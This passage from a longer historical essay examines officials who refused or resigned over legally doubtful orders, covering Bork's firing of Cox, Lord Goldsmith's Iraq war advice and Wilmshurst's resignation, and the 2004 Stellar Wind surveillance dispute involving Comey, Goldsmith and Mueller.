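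Bork also made the firing easy. Had he refused, Nixon would have had to find someone outside the department's line of succession, which might have taken only a day or two, and Cox would have kept his post in the meantime. Nobody knows whether mass resignations would have followed, as Bork feared, or whether Nixon would have backed down sooner.

Bork has also been suspected of acting out of ambition. Nixon asked him that night whether he wanted to be attorney general, and Bork said it would be inappropriate. In a memoir published after his death, Bork wrote that Nixon promised him the next Supreme Court seat after the firing. This is compatible with his 1973 testimony that Haig did not mention the Supreme Court when pressing him to fire Cox, and a promise made after the firing could not have induced it. Earlier in the scandal, Bork had also declined to become Nixon's chief defence lawyer.

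In 1987 senators had to decide how much Robert Bork's role in Watergate should count in his nomination to the Supreme Court. The newspaper columnist Anthony Lewis argued in *Bork's role in Watergate must be considered* (1987) that it raised important questions about him. The Senate rejected him 58 to 42, for many reasons besides Watergate. Truthdig's *Robert Bork* later defended him against the charge that he had been Nixon's accomplice.

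The order of succession helped Nixon, whatever one thinks of Bork's decision. Each refusal passed the authority to fire Cox to the next man, and the Senate had obtained assurances only from the top two. Each departure also made another refusal look riskier, because the department had fewer leaders left. Richardson and Ruckelshaus could refuse with clear consciences partly because someone behind them would keep the department running.

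### Nixon gets his firing and loses the tapes

Nixon had hoped that firing Cox on Saturday night would end the pursuit of the tapes. That evening Cox said in a statement that Congress and ultimately the American people would now have to decide whether theirs would remain "a government of laws and not of men". Western Union reported a record 71,000 telegrams to Washington in the first 36 hours. In a poll for NBC published that Tuesday, 44 per cent of respondents favoured impeaching Nixon and 43 per cent opposed it. The gap was well within the margin of error, but it was the first time that supporters had outnumbered opponents. Gallup found Nixon's approval at 27 per cent, though it had been only slightly above 30 in the summer. Members of the House introduced more than 20 impeachment resolutions, and the House Judiciary Committee began considering impeachment at the end of the month.

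Haig called the reaction a "firestorm". On Tuesday 23 October, three days after the firing, Nixon's lawyer told Sirica that the president would hand over the tapes. The same day, Bork formally revoked the regulation that had protected Cox, backdating the change to Sunday 21 October. By Friday Nixon was promising a new special prosecutor. The Harvard Crimson (1973) reported that Democrats in Congress doubted the new prosecutor would be free to act independently.

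The new prosecutor was Leon Jaworski, a Texas lawyer who had prosecuted German war criminals for the US Army. In its 1987 public account, the Justice Department credited Bork with choosing him and persuading Nixon to accept him. The internal chronology also includes Doyle's version, in which Haig proposed candidates, telephoned Jaworski himself and seemed to Jaworski to be in charge. Jaworski took office on 5 November under a regulation almost identical to the old one. The new regulation added that the president could not have him removed, even for extraordinary improprieties, without a consensus among named congressional leaders.

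The White House said that two of the subpoenaed conversations had not been recorded. Another tape had a gap of eighteen and a half minutes. Jaworski used the tapes he received and in April 1974 subpoenaed 64 more conversations. Nixon's lawyers argued that no court should settle a dispute within the executive branch. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in July, partly because the regulation that Bork had revoked and then reissued gave Jaworski express power to contest executive privilege. One of the tapes showed Nixon approving a plan, six days after the break-in, to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's investigation. Nixon announced his resignation on 8 August.

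### *Nader v. Bork*

Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, and three members of Congress had meanwhile sued Bork over the firing. On 14 November 1973, Gesell dismissed Nader from the case for lack of standing, the legal stake a person needs to sue, but held that the members of Congress had standing because they were considering impeachment and new legislation. He would not reinstate Cox, who had gone back to Harvard and had not joined the suit.

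Judge Gesell ruled the firing illegal because the regulation was still in force on 20 October and Cox had done nothing that justified removal under its terms. Bork's lawyers argued that revoking the regulation three days later had corrected any fault. Gesell rejected this argument because the regulation required the special prosecutor's consent before his office could end, and because Bork had abolished the office and then restored it within three weeks. Gesell called this reversal "simply a ruse" to get rid of Cox.

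An appeals court later vacated the judgment as moot because there was no longer a live dispute to decide. The judgment lost its legal force, but the court did not settle whether Gesell had been right. The Supreme Court's tapes ruling supports him on the main point, since the justices held that Jaworski's regulation bound the executive branch while it was in force. They also noted that the attorney general could in theory revoke it, which is harder to reconcile with Gesell's view that the office could not end without the prosecutor's consent.

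The case became an issue again in 1987, when the White House described it as a ruling on the revocation alone. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Response Prepared to White House Analysis of Judge Bork's Record* (1987), which consultants wrote for the committee's Democratic chairman, Joseph Biden, pointed out that the order declared the firing itself illegal. The consultants were campaigning against Bork, but the text of the order supports their reading.

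### What the refusals caused

Richardson's earliest refusal had the clearest direct effect. He threatened to resign on 15 October, five days after Nixon's vice-president had resigned in a corruption scandal, and the White House dropped its plan to immediately fire Cox. The delay gave Cox time to put his objections in writing and explain them on television. On the Saturday, the two departures delayed the firing by a few hours at most.

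The resignations probably mattered most for how people understood Cox's firing. Nixon could have presented the removal of Cox, a Democrat with ties to the Kennedys, as a dispute with a partisan prosecutor. It was much harder to call Richardson partisan, because he was a Republican whom Nixon had appointed to three cabinet posts. The resignations also gave reporters a second story that night. But some of the anger would surely have come anyway, because Cox had already told a television audience that the president was trying to get round a court order.

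Court orders and the threat of impeachment, rather than the refusals, produced the tapes. Two courts had ordered Nixon to surrender them before anyone resigned, and he gave in on the day his lawyers had to answer to Sirica. Without the threat of impeachment from Congress, he might have waited for the anger to pass. A congressional committee controlled by the opposition party had also obtained the promise that gave Richardson and Ruckelshaus their reason to refuse. Congress later protected special prosecutors by statute in the Ethics in Government Act of 1978. In Germany in 1933, by contrast, Hartinger's indictments had ended up locked in a party boss's desk. Richardson explained his resignation to reporters in the Justice Department's Great Hall three days after the firing, a few hours before Nixon's lawyer gave up the tapes.

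## Britain's legal advice on the Iraq war, 2003

In March 2003, British government lawyers disagreed about whether their country could lawfully invade Iraq. Outsiders saw very little of this disagreement, whereas Americans had learned of the refusals of October 1973 the night they happened. The Foreign Office's lawyers thought an invasion would be illegal without a further decision by the UN Security Council. The attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, at first agreed. On 7 March he told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that there was a reasonable case that an invasion would be lawful without one, and within a week he had decided that it would be lawful. One Foreign Office lawyer resigned, and the war started two days later.

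The decision to go to war gave Blair no new power at home, and he let the House of Commons vote on it although no law required him to, so it was not a power grab. But the people who had to carry out the decision wanted legal cover for the same reasons as officials in the other cases, and there is an unusually full record of how they got it. The Iraq Inquiry, chaired by the retired civil servant Sir John Chilcot, collected the drafts, minutes and testimony and reported in 2016. Most of what follows comes from its *Advice on the legal basis for military action*.

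### Resolution 1441 and the revival argument

Under the UN Charter, states may use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. In November 1990 the Council adopted resolution 678, which authorised force against Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. In April 1991 it set the terms of a ceasefire in resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction.

British government lawyers had long held that the ceasefire only suspended the 1990 authority to use force, and that this authority would revive if Iraq committed a "material breach", meaning one serious enough to destroy the basis of the ceasefire. Britain had relied on this revival argument for military action in 1993 and 1998, though Goldsmith conceded that few academic lawyers accepted it. openDemocracy's *Was Britain's military action in Iraq legal* sets out one objection, that the Council had authorised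 force to get Iraq out of Kuwait but never to disarm it. The government answered that resolution 678 also authorised force to restore peace and security in the area.

The United States thought any member state could judge for itself whether there had been a breach, and Goldsmith knew of no other country that shared this view. Britain thought only the Council could declare a breach, so its lawyers had to find a decision by the Council. The only recent candidate was resolution 1441, which the Council had adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002.

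In that resolution the Council found Iraq already in material breach but gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. It said that any false declaration or failure to cooperate fully would be a further material breach, to be reported to the Council "for assessment". The Council would then meet to "consider the situation". The negotiators had deliberately left open what would happen if the Council could not agree.

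Supporters of war argued that the Council had condemned in advance any further breach and had promised only a discussion. France and Russia had tried and failed to make the use of force depend on a further decision. Opponents replied that the words "for assessment" must mean something. Goldsmith observed that if the Council only had to discuss the matter, war could go ahead even when an overwhelming majority of its members opposed it.

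### Wood's warning and Straw's reply

In January 2003 the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, told US vice-president Dick Cheney that Britain would be "ok" if it sought a second Security Council resolution and failed to get one, as it had been over Kosovo in 1999. Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's legal adviser and head of its lawyers, wrote to Straw on 24 January that Kosovo was no precedent, because Britain had acted there to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe and nobody had put a draft resolution to the Council. He warned that using force against Iraq without the Council's authority "would amount to the crime of aggression".

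Straw replied, "I note your advice, but I do not accept it." He wrote that as home secretary he had often found a second reasonable view even on questions that looked settled. He added that international law was uncertain and that no international court would resolve the matter as a domestic court would. Wood later testified that the absence of a court should make government lawyers stricter, since no judge would correct them.

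Straw was right that Wood's advice was not final. In Britain the attorney general's opinion settles legal disputes inside the government, and Goldsmith had not yet given a formal one. Wood's department had also set out both views when it asked for that opinion in December. But Goldsmith disliked the tone of Straw's letter, and on 3 February he reminded Straw that government lawyers owe ministers their honest opinion, "not the advice which they think others want to hear". The Iraq Inquiry called this intervention "timely and justified". Sir Franklin Berman, Wood's predecessor, told the inquiry that ministers who shopped around for a convenient legal view would cause chaos.

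Goldsmith agreed with Wood at the time. On 14 January he had handed Blair a draft opinion that resolution 1441 did not revive the authority to use force without a further Security Council decision. Straw and Wood had probably not seen the draft when they exchanged letters.

Blair's staff delayed asking for a formal opinion. In November Goldsmith warned Blair's chief of staff that he was "not at all optimistic" about the law and offered to advise straight away. The chief of staff suggested meeting before Christmas, and at that meeting Blair's aides told Goldsmith that they were not yet asking for advice. Goldsmith later said they had discouraged him. Asked about this, Blair said only that his team had known they would need formal advice when the time came to decide. He said separately that he had voiced no legal doubts to Bush or in public early in 2003 because doing so would have alarmed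 the Americans and dramatically affected Saddam Hussein. The delay allowed ministers to sound certain about the law. On 14 November Straw told the Cabinet that Britain needed no second resolution, two days after Goldsmith had told him that only the Security Council could decide whether Iraq had seriously breached the existing one.

### The opinion of 7 March

Goldsmith credited three influences with changing his mind. Sir Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador to the UN, told him that the French and Russians had lost the argument over a second resolution and knew it. Straw, who had negotiated much of the text, made the same case in a long letter. On 10 February, Goldsmith met the US government's lawyers in Washington. They told him that President Bush's only red line in the negotiations was that he would not give other countries a veto, and that the French had understood this. Goldsmith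 found it hard to believe that such experienced negotiators had conceded the one thing they were told not to.

This was one side's account of a negotiation held mostly in private. Goldsmith asked the Americans for proof that the French had accepted it, but they could not find a French statement confirming it. He did not ask the French because, he testified, a British attorney general seen consulting Paris during a diplomatic stand-off would have signalled weakness to Saddam Hussein. Straw said he would have arranged contact with the French if Goldsmith had asked.

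Goldsmith's formal opinion to Blair on 7 March was long and openly doubtful. "Arguments can be made on both sides," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in JURIST's *Iraq war legal advice [UK AG]* (2005). He thought a second resolution was "the safest legal course", but accepted that "a reasonable case" could be made for acting without one. That case would hold only if Britain had hard evidence that Iraq was not complying, and the UN weapons inspectors' views on this would be "highly significant". He warned that a court "might well conclude" that the Security Council had to decide again.

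Goldsmith nevertheless regarded this as a "green light". Earlier attorneys general had approved the 1998 strikes on Iraq and the Kosovo campaign on legal arguments they considered no more than reasonable, and he followed their practice.

### The demand for a yes or no

Those who would have to act on the opinion did not think it was enough. Before a ministerial meeting on 11 March, Ministry of Defence lawyers described it as "equivocal" and noted that soldiers who disobey a lawful order commit an offence, so the head of the armed forces needed to know that his orders were lawful. At the meeting, the cabinet secretary, Sir Andrew Turnbull, asked for something to reassure civil servants too. Blair's communications director, Alastair Campbell, wrote in his diary that Blair was "really irritated".

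On 12 March the ministry's chief lawyer wrote to Goldsmith's office on behalf of Admiral Sir Michael Boyce, the chief of the defence staff, to ask whether the war was lawful or unlawful. Juliet Wheldon, the Treasury Solicitor and head of the government's legal service, visited Goldsmith to ask the same question. Britain had recently joined the International Criminal Court, and Goldsmith understood them to be worried about personal liability.

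According to Campbell's diary for 11 March, Goldsmith told Blair that he wished he could be clearer but that the advice was nuanced. Two days later, Goldsmith told his officials that "the better view" was that Britain could lawfully use force without a second resolution. On 14 March his office sent the ministry written confirmation, and Boyce got the one-line assurance he wanted for his orders.

Goldsmith said in his defence that he had answered a new question. On 7 March he had considered only whether there was a reasonable case that the war was lawful, and once he found one, he had no need to go further. Then the armed forces and the civil service asked whether the war was lawful, and he thought people who might face prosecution deserved a clear answer. He testified that he had no new legal arguments and that, with hindsight, he had been "overly cautious" on 7 March. Two other senior lawyers,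 the international law professor Christopher Greenwood and the former Conservative attorney general Lord Mayhew, agreed with his conclusion.

Newspapers later alleged that two of Blair's allies, Lord Falconer and Baroness Morgan, had forced Goldsmith into his decision at a meeting on 13 March. Goldsmith called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Morgan denied that anyone had challenged his legal analysis. The timing supports their denials, because Goldsmith told his officials of his decision at lunchtime and met Falconer and Morgan at the end of the day.

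On 7 March Goldsmith called the legal case for war reasonable, but a lawyer can think a case reasonable and still expect to lose it. Less than a week later he called it "the better view", which is a claim that it ought to win. By then British troops were already in the Gulf and the Americans wanted to attack within days. He may already have leaned towards the government's side on 7 March without saying so. Neither Boyce nor Wheldon asked for a particular answer, and both had good reason to insist on certainty. Yet their question left no room for the honest reply Goldsmith had given the week before, and anything short of yes would have endangered British participation. Blair testified that he might have had to tell Bush that Britain could not take part if Goldsmith had come down on the other side. Goldsmith therefore had something close to a veto, at least over Britain's part in the war. He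 denied that the consequences for the government or for the troops' deployment affected his judgment.

### What the Cabinet and Parliament saw

Goldsmith told Straw on 13 March that he might need to tell the Cabinet that the legal issues were "finely balanced". Straw warned him that the Cabinet leaked and suggested that he hand out a standard text with a few comments. According to the note by Straw's office, Goldsmith agreed. He later disputed part of that account.

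On 17 March, Goldsmith published his position as a short written answer in Parliament. The Irish Times' *Lord Goldsmith sets out his advice on legality of action against Iraq* reports that he derived the authority to use force from the combined effect of resolutions 678, 687 and 1441. He mentioned neither the competing arguments nor the risk of losing in court. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Iain Macleod, a lawyer who helped draft the answer, agreed with Wood that the team was in "advocacy mode". The team knew Goldsmith's view and was looking for the clearest way to present it.

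The Cabinet received the same short text that day, with Goldsmith present to answer questions. Blair testified that ministers did not want to join a legal debate and "just wanted to know" whether the attorney general thought the war lawful. The Iraq Inquiry reports that another witness could not see how the Cabinet could have questioned Goldsmith's judgment. Most ministers had not read the opinion of 7 March, which might have given them more to discuss. The Commons voted for war the next day, by 412 to 149.

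Goldsmith's conclusion also depended on Iraq having failed to comply, which he could not establish himself. On 14 March his office asked Blair to confirm this, and Blair's private secretary replied that it was the prime minister's "unequivocal view". Chilcot's team could not tell what specific grounds Blair had relied on. He had not sought considered advice from across the government, and the inspectors were by then reporting better cooperation. Blair was therefore relying on legal advice that rested on his own judgement of the facts, and no committee of ministers examined the two together.

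Chilcot concluded that senior ministers should have done so and that the Cabinet should have seen the full opinion. The inquiry also found that Goldsmith should have been asked for written advice reflecting his position on 17 March, as Legal Business reported. Chilcot called the circumstances in which the government decided it had a legal basis for war "far from satisfactory". He did not say whether the war was legal, because he thought only a properly constituted and internationally recognised court could settle this, according to Scottish Legal News' *Iraq Inquiry*.

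### Elizabeth Wilmshurst's resignation

Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office with 29 years in government service, resigned on 18 March. She wrote in a minute to Wood that she could not agree that force was lawful without a second resolution. She said she could not "in conscience" go along with advice that it was, and that an illegal war of this size "amounts to the crime of aggression". The New Statesman (2023) printed this passage in a reader's letter.

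She testified that all the Foreign Office lawyers working on the question had shared Wood's view of the law. Wood stayed in his post. According to BBC News' *Profile* (2010), she was the only civil servant to resign in protest at the decision.

Wilmshurst's departure could not stop the war, because nobody needed her signature and Goldsmith had already overruled her department. Her departure also did little to inform the public at first. The press guessed at her reasons, but a Foreign Office spokesman refused to discuss them, as The Independent's *Straw aide quits over war* reported at the time. Her reasons stayed in a government file for two years, whereas Richardson had explained his to the press within three days.

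The Foreign Office first refused requests for Wilmshurst's resignation minute under Britain's new freedom of information law, then released it to the BBC in March 2005 with one passage blanked out. The missing passage soon became public too. In it, Wilmshurst wrote that Goldsmith had led the department's lawyers to believe he agreed with them until his opinion of 7 March 2003, and that his view had since changed again. Ministers still refused to publish that opinion, according to JURIST's *UK government under pressure over Iraq war legal advice* (2005). They did tell Parliament that her resignation had been "honourable" (Hansard, the official record, 2005).

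Five weeks later, after excerpts had leaked to the press, the government published the opinion in full. A general election was a week away, and voters could now compare the doubts of 7 March with the certainty of 17 March. Blair won with a reduced majority.

### Sir Jonathan Jones and the Internal Market Bill, 2020

In September 2020 Sir Jonathan Jones resigned as Treasury Solicitor, the post Wheldon had held in 2003, over a bill on trade within the United Kingdom. The bill would have let Boris Johnson's government override parts of the Brexit withdrawal agreement that concerned Northern Ireland. On the day Jones left, a minister told the Commons that it would break international law "in a very specific and limited way". The attorney general, Suella Braverman, defended it by arguing that Parliament is sovereign and may legislate contrary to a treaty. Lord Keen, the government's law officer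 for Scotland, resigned a week later. This time the measure still had to pass through Parliament, and in November the House of Lords voted by a large majority to remove the clauses that overrode the agreement. The government dropped them in December, after agreeing with the European Union on how to apply the Northern Ireland terms. The resignations gave the bill's opponents a strong argument, but the Lords' votes and the agreement with the EU probably did more to end the plan.

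## The surveillance dispute of March 2004

In March 2004, a year after Lord Goldsmith resolved his doubts about the legality of invading Iraq in the government's favour, lawyers at the US Justice Department refused to certify President George W. Bush's secret surveillance programme because they doubted that it was legal. Bush renewed it without their certification on 11 March, but changed it eight days later, when the heads of the Justice Department and the FBI were ready to resign.

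Most people know the story from James Comey's testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in May 2007. Comey had been deputy attorney general during the dispute. Wittes (2007), in *James Comey's Damning Testimony*, called the central scene "the stuff of Hollywood movies". Records released since support most of Comey's account. They also show that the lawyers objected mainly to one part of the programme and wanted to save the rest, and that within four months the Justice Department had a court's approval for the part they had stopped.

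The fullest record comes from the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009), the internal watchdogs of the Justice and Defense Departments and the main intelligence agencies, who interviewed about 200 people. They published a short *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* in July 2009. The government released their classified report, still heavily censored, in April 2015 after The New York Times sued for it. Their evidence comes more from the lawyers who refused than from the White House, because Comey and his allies gave interviews and had kept notes, while two of the main White House figures declined to talk. A third, the White House counsel Alberto Gonzales, gave an interview, but a lawyer for the president advised him not to say what Bush had known.

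### The programme and its renewals

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice-President Dick Cheney asked what more the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could do with wider powers. The main obstacle was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which generally requires the government to get an order from a secret court before it wiretaps people in the United States for intelligence purposes. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, thought this process was too slow. Cheney's lawyer, David Addington, drafted an order that bypassed the court, and President Bush signed it on 4 October 2001.

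The programme, code-named Stellar Wind, had three parts. The NSA could intercept the content of phone calls and internet messages if it had probable cause to believe that one party was involved in international terrorism. It also collected telephone metadata (the numbers, date, time and length of each call) and internet metadata (the equivalent addressing details for online messages) in bulk, and searched them for chains of contacts around a suspect. The first order also allowed the NSA to intercept messages sent entirely within the United States. Hayden said he had not noticed this until Addington pointed it out, and that he told Addington the NSA would not do it.

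Each surveillance order lasted 30 to 60 days. Before it expired, intelligence officials wrote a memorandum on the terrorist threat, and the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) advised whether the threat was serious enough to make warrantless searches reasonable under the Constitution. The attorney general then certified the new order "as to form and legality". This review was partly for show, since the White House had supplied the memorandum's closing paragraph, which recommended renewal. John Rizzo, the CIA lawyer who called OLC's opinions a "golden shield", sometimes sent drafts back because they did not make a compelling case for renewal.

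No law required the attorney general's certification. Gonzales said that it reassured the NSA, which was doing something it had never done before, and that it would be useful for "purely political considerations" if Congress or an inspector general ever investigated. John Ashcroft, the attorney general, signed the first certification on the day he learned the programme existed.

### Yoo's opinions

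John Yoo, a deputy head of OLC who also worked on its interrogation opinions, was the only lawyer in the office whom the White House allowed to know about the programme. His superior, Jay Bybee, never learned of it. Two deputies normally reviewed every OLC opinion before it went to the head of the office, so Yoo's secret work escaped the usual checks.

Yoo wrote two opinions on a hypothetical surveillance programme in September and October 2001. His first opinion on the real programme is dated 2 November, four weeks after Bush had approved it and Ashcroft had certified it. In that opinion, Yoo admitted that the programme was "in tension with FISA", which made wiretapping outside its terms a crime. But he argued that treating FISA as the only lawful route would interfere with the president's constitutional power to defend the country. He concluded that lawyers should read the statute more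 narrowly unless Congress had clearly said that it meant to restrict the president in matters of national security, and he thought it had not. On his reading, FISA was a "safe harbor", a procedure that guaranteed legality but that the president could choose not to use.

Yoo also argued that the surveillance did not violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. He compared a phone call entering or leaving the country to a traveller, whom officials may search at the border without a warrant. He said the amendment was aimed mainly at police abuses and did not restrict surveillance in direct support of military operations. In any case, he thought, the danger of another attack made the surveillance reasonable. In May 2002 he repeated much of this in a letter to Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, the surveillance court's new presiding judge, according to *Domestic Collection and Stellar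 Wind* (2016), a post on the national security writer Marcy Wheeler's blog, emptywheel.

The NSA's lawyers did not see the opinions. When the agency's general counsel asked for a copy, Addington refused and read him a paragraph or two over a secure phone line. The general counsel still told Hayden that the programme was lawful. Another NSA lawyer told investigators that he felt no need to read Yoo's work, because what mattered to him was whether "Justice was comfortable with it".

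### What Philbin and Goldsmith found

Yoo left in May 2003, after Ashcroft had blocked the White House from making him head of OLC. Patrick Philbin, another OLC deputy, took over his part in the renewals. Addington told him the job was to review the threat memoranda and advise Ashcroft on recertifying the program. Philbin decided to read Yoo's opinions as well.

Philbin soon noticed that Yoo had not mentioned a FISA clause that lets the president wiretap without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. Yoo had assumed that the act did not expressly cover wartime, but in this clause Congress had considered war and set a limit. Philbin also visited the NSA three times that summer and began to think that the opinions did not accurately describe what the agency was doing.

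Even so, Philbin did not try to stop the programme. In August he told Ashcroft that the legal analysis was faulty but the conclusions were probably right, and that Ashcroft could keep certifying while he wrote a better opinion. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor unrelated to the British attorney general of the same surname, became head of OLC in October and learned about the programme the next month. After a five-minute briefing he remarked, "That doesn't seem so bad." Within three weeks he had changed his mind about Yoo's reasoning, though he still advised Ashcroft to certify the renewals of December and January. Goldsmith later gave Philbin much of the credit for the review. He thought 99 out of 100 lawyers in Philbin's position would have relied on the existing opinions.

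Philbin and Goldsmith needed a new legal basis and found one in the resolution that Congress had passed three days after the attacks, which let the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. They argued that spying on an enemy is a normal part of fighting it, so Congress had authorised the NSA to intercept al-Qaeda's messages despite FISA. This was safer than Yoo's argument because it relied on Congress's consent instead of the president's power to override a statute. But it justified only surveillance of that enemy, and the programme went further.

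The part of the program that Philbin and Goldsmith could not defend was the bulk collection of internet metadata. Censors have blacked out most of the passages that identify it, but the leaked NSA inspector general's report and the court order that followed the dispute make this clear. One problem seems to have been that the NSA collected more than the president's orders allowed. The first order covered metadata only where one end of the communication was abroad or neither party was known to be a US citizen, and bulk collection inevitably gathered much else. According to Goldsmith's notes, Ashcroft complained that the NSA had exceeded both the orders and Yoo's opinions. The collection of telephone metadata survived the review, probably because phone companies already kept call records and could hand over copies, whereas the NSA had to take internet data from the lines itself.

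Goldsmith and Philbin were not applying an especially strict test. Comey explained that OLC looks for the best reading of the law when the government proposes something new, but asks only whether reasonable arguments support a programme that is already running. Lord Goldsmith had approved the Iraq war on much the same standard in his opinion of 7 March 2003. In early March 2004, Philbin and Goldsmith still hoped to justify most of Stellar Wind on this basis.

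Gonzales forced a decision on 5 March, six days before the current order expired, by asking for a letter confirming that Yoo's opinions "covered the program". Goldsmith and Philbin reread the opinions and decided they could not write it, because Yoo had not properly described the collection that worried them, let alone justified it. Until Gonzales's request, the department had kept certifying a doubtful programme while it looked for better arguments. Afterwards, Goldsmith told investigators, the "presumption in favor of legality flipped".

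### Six days of argument

On 4 March Comey had lunch with Ashcroft and explained the problem with the programme. Ashcroft agreed with him and told him to "just fix it". Three hours later Ashcroft went into hospital with severe pancreatitis. The next day Goldsmith advised in writing that Comey could exercise the attorney general's powers, and the department sent a copy to Gonzales.

Gonzales and Addington heard Goldsmith's conclusions on 6 March and rejected them the following day. They had told him several times in previous months that they would stop the programme if the department found no legal support for it. Early on 9 March Gonzales asked for a 30-day extension to give Ashcroft time to recover, and Goldsmith refused. At noon Cheney met intelligence officials and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, without anyone from the department's leadership. According to Mueller's notes, Cheney suggested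 that Bush might have to renew the programme without the department. Mueller replied that he "could have a problem with that".

Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin joined a third meeting that afternoon. Cheney warned Comey that he would be risking thousands of lives. Comey offered to support renewal without the part he thought unlawful, and didn't argue about the programme's value. The White House said it could not accept the change.

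The White House had some reason to feel ambushed. Ashcroft had certified the programme more than 20 times, and Gonzales said he first heard the objections in detail on 5 March. Goldsmith insisted he had been "crystal clear" in December that OLC had doubts, but agreed he had been more specific in March. Addington had slowed the review by resisting requests to let more lawyers, including Comey, take part.

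On 10 March Cheney and Gonzales briefed the leaders of Congress and its intelligence committees, again without the Justice Department. Gonzales wrote in his notes, and later testified, that the leaders thought the programme should continue. Three of the Democrats present publicly contradicted him. Gonzales told investigators that he had added one of the notes, a comment by the House Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi that "everyone is comfortable", a day or so after the meeting.

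### The hospital visit

That evening Bush sent Gonzales and Andrew Card, his chief of staff, to see Ashcroft, who had had surgery the day before and was on morphine. Comey heard they were coming and had his driver turn on the emergency lights to get there first. Goldsmith and Philbin followed, and Mueller told the FBI agents guarding Ashcroft not to let anyone remove Comey from the room. According to Philbin, the agents checked whether Gonzales and Card had Secret Service officers with them, apparently because they feared a stand-off.

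Gonzales and Card arrived at 7.35 and left at 7.40, according to the guards' log. Gonzales carried the new order in an envelope. Comey testified that Ashcroft raised his head from the pillow, explained his objections "in very strong terms", and then said that it didn't matter because Comey was the attorney general. Philbin remembered it similarly. According to Goldsmith's notes, Ashcroft also protested that the White House had told officials at other agencies about the programme but would not let him tell his own chief of staff.

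Gonzales remembered a milder conversation, in which Ashcroft said that others had told him it would be "improvident" to sign, and that he was no longer the attorney general. Gonzales did not recall Ashcroft agreeing with Comey. He said that he and Card had wanted Ashcroft to know what the congressional leaders thought, and that they would not have asked him to sign unless he was fit to do so. Card told Mueller the next day that neither he nor Gonzales had known Comey was in charge. It is hard to believe that Gonzales did not know. The department had sent him Goldsmith's memorandum, Ashcroft's chief of staff had checked that the White House had received notice of Comey's role, and Goldsmith remembered Gonzales mentioning that role on 9 March.

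Comey told the Senate that the visit to Ashcroft's sickbed was a close call, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel told of a sickbed face-off*. It was probably less close than he thought, since Ashcroft had already sided with him over lunch, although Ashcroft was heavily medicated and might have signed anyway. The visit did not decide whether the programme continued, because by the next morning the White House had found someone else to sign.

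### The White House counsel signs

On 11 March Bush renewed the programme, and Gonzales certified it in place of the attorney general. The new order explicitly relied on the president's powers as commander-in-chief. The New York Times reported in 2015 that the order was also meant to justify the bulk collection retroactively, by treating the NSA as having "acquired" metadata only when an analyst searched for it. Gonzales told Goldsmith by phone that Bush had now interpreted the law and that the department must not contradict him.

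Comey wrote a resignation letter, and Goldsmith and several other officials considered leaving too. Comey later testified that he delayed because Ashcroft's chief of staff asked him to wait until Ashcroft was well enough to resign with him. On 12 March Mueller drafted a letter by hand, saying that he would withdraw the FBI from the programme and resign if Bush ordered it to continue without further legal advice from the attorney general. He did not need to deliver the letter because he told Bush in person.

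Bush saw both Comey and Mueller that morning. Comey thought from Bush's reaction that the president had not been fully briefed by his staff on the department's objections, and told him that his staff had known about the objections for weeks. Bush replied that he needed only until 6 May, when the order would expire, and that he would end the programme then if Congress had not changed the law. Mueller then told Bush that he might resign, and Bush asked him to work with Comey on a solution.

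The records show that the White House retreated more slowly than The Washington Times (2007) suggested when it reported Comey's testimony as showing that Bush had overruled Gonzales and ordered changes. On 16 March Comey sent Gonzales written advice on which activities the president could lawfully continue, adding that ignoring an act of Congress raised "serious issues" about the duty to inform Congress. emptywheel's *In 2003, OLC Doubled Down on Unlimited (de)Classification Authority for the President* interprets this as a tactic, because Congress might limit the programme if more members knew about it. Gonzales replied the same evening that Comey had misunderstood what Bush expected of the department, since the president had already settled the legal question.

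In the meantime the Justice Department kept helping with surveillance it had refused to certify. Mueller asked whether agents of the FBI, which is part of the department, could keep working on the programme, and Comey decided not to stop them. Goldsmith justified this in a one-page memorandum, reasoning that Bush's decision that the programme was lawful bound the whole executive branch, including Comey.

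On 19 March Bush changed the order. The inspectors general's account attributes this to the prospect that Ashcroft, Comey, Mueller and others would resign. That explanation fits the timing better than the legal arguments do, since Gonzales had dismissed those three days earlier. Bush gave a similar explanation in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), writing that he had thought of the Saturday Night Massacre and did not want to repeat it, or to see the secret programmes exposed while his administration fell apart. It was also an election year. Nixon could count on Bork when Richardson and Ruckelshaus left, but Bush would also have lost the head of the FBI, whose agents followed up the NSA's leads.

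### What changed and what did not

Bush's most important change on 19 March was to withdraw permission for the bulk collection of internet metadata. According to the leaked NSA report, the agency had a week to stop and block access to the data it already held, and it did so on 26 March. Bush also narrowed the rules on content. The NSA could now intercept international messages only if it had reasonable grounds to believe that one party belonged to or worked for al-Qaeda, an affiliate, or another terrorist group that the president had found to be in armed conflict with the United States and to threaten attacks there.

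The NSA continued its other surveillance, collecting telephone metadata in bulk and intercepting content without court orders. That month Bush formally declared all his earlier orders lawful. Gonzales, rather than the attorney general, certified the changes of 19 March.

On 6 May Goldsmith approved what remained of the programme on the department's behalf, in his *Review of the Legality of the STELLAR WIND Program* (2004). He argued first that Congress had authorised the surveillance when it authorised force against al-Qaeda. If that was doubtful, he thought lawyers should resolve the ambiguity in the president's favour to avoid a constitutional conflict. If that failed, he argued that FISA was unconstitutional as applied to wartime surveillance of the enemy. This last argument resembles Yoo's of 2001, but Goldsmith used it only as a fallback, and for a narrower programme.

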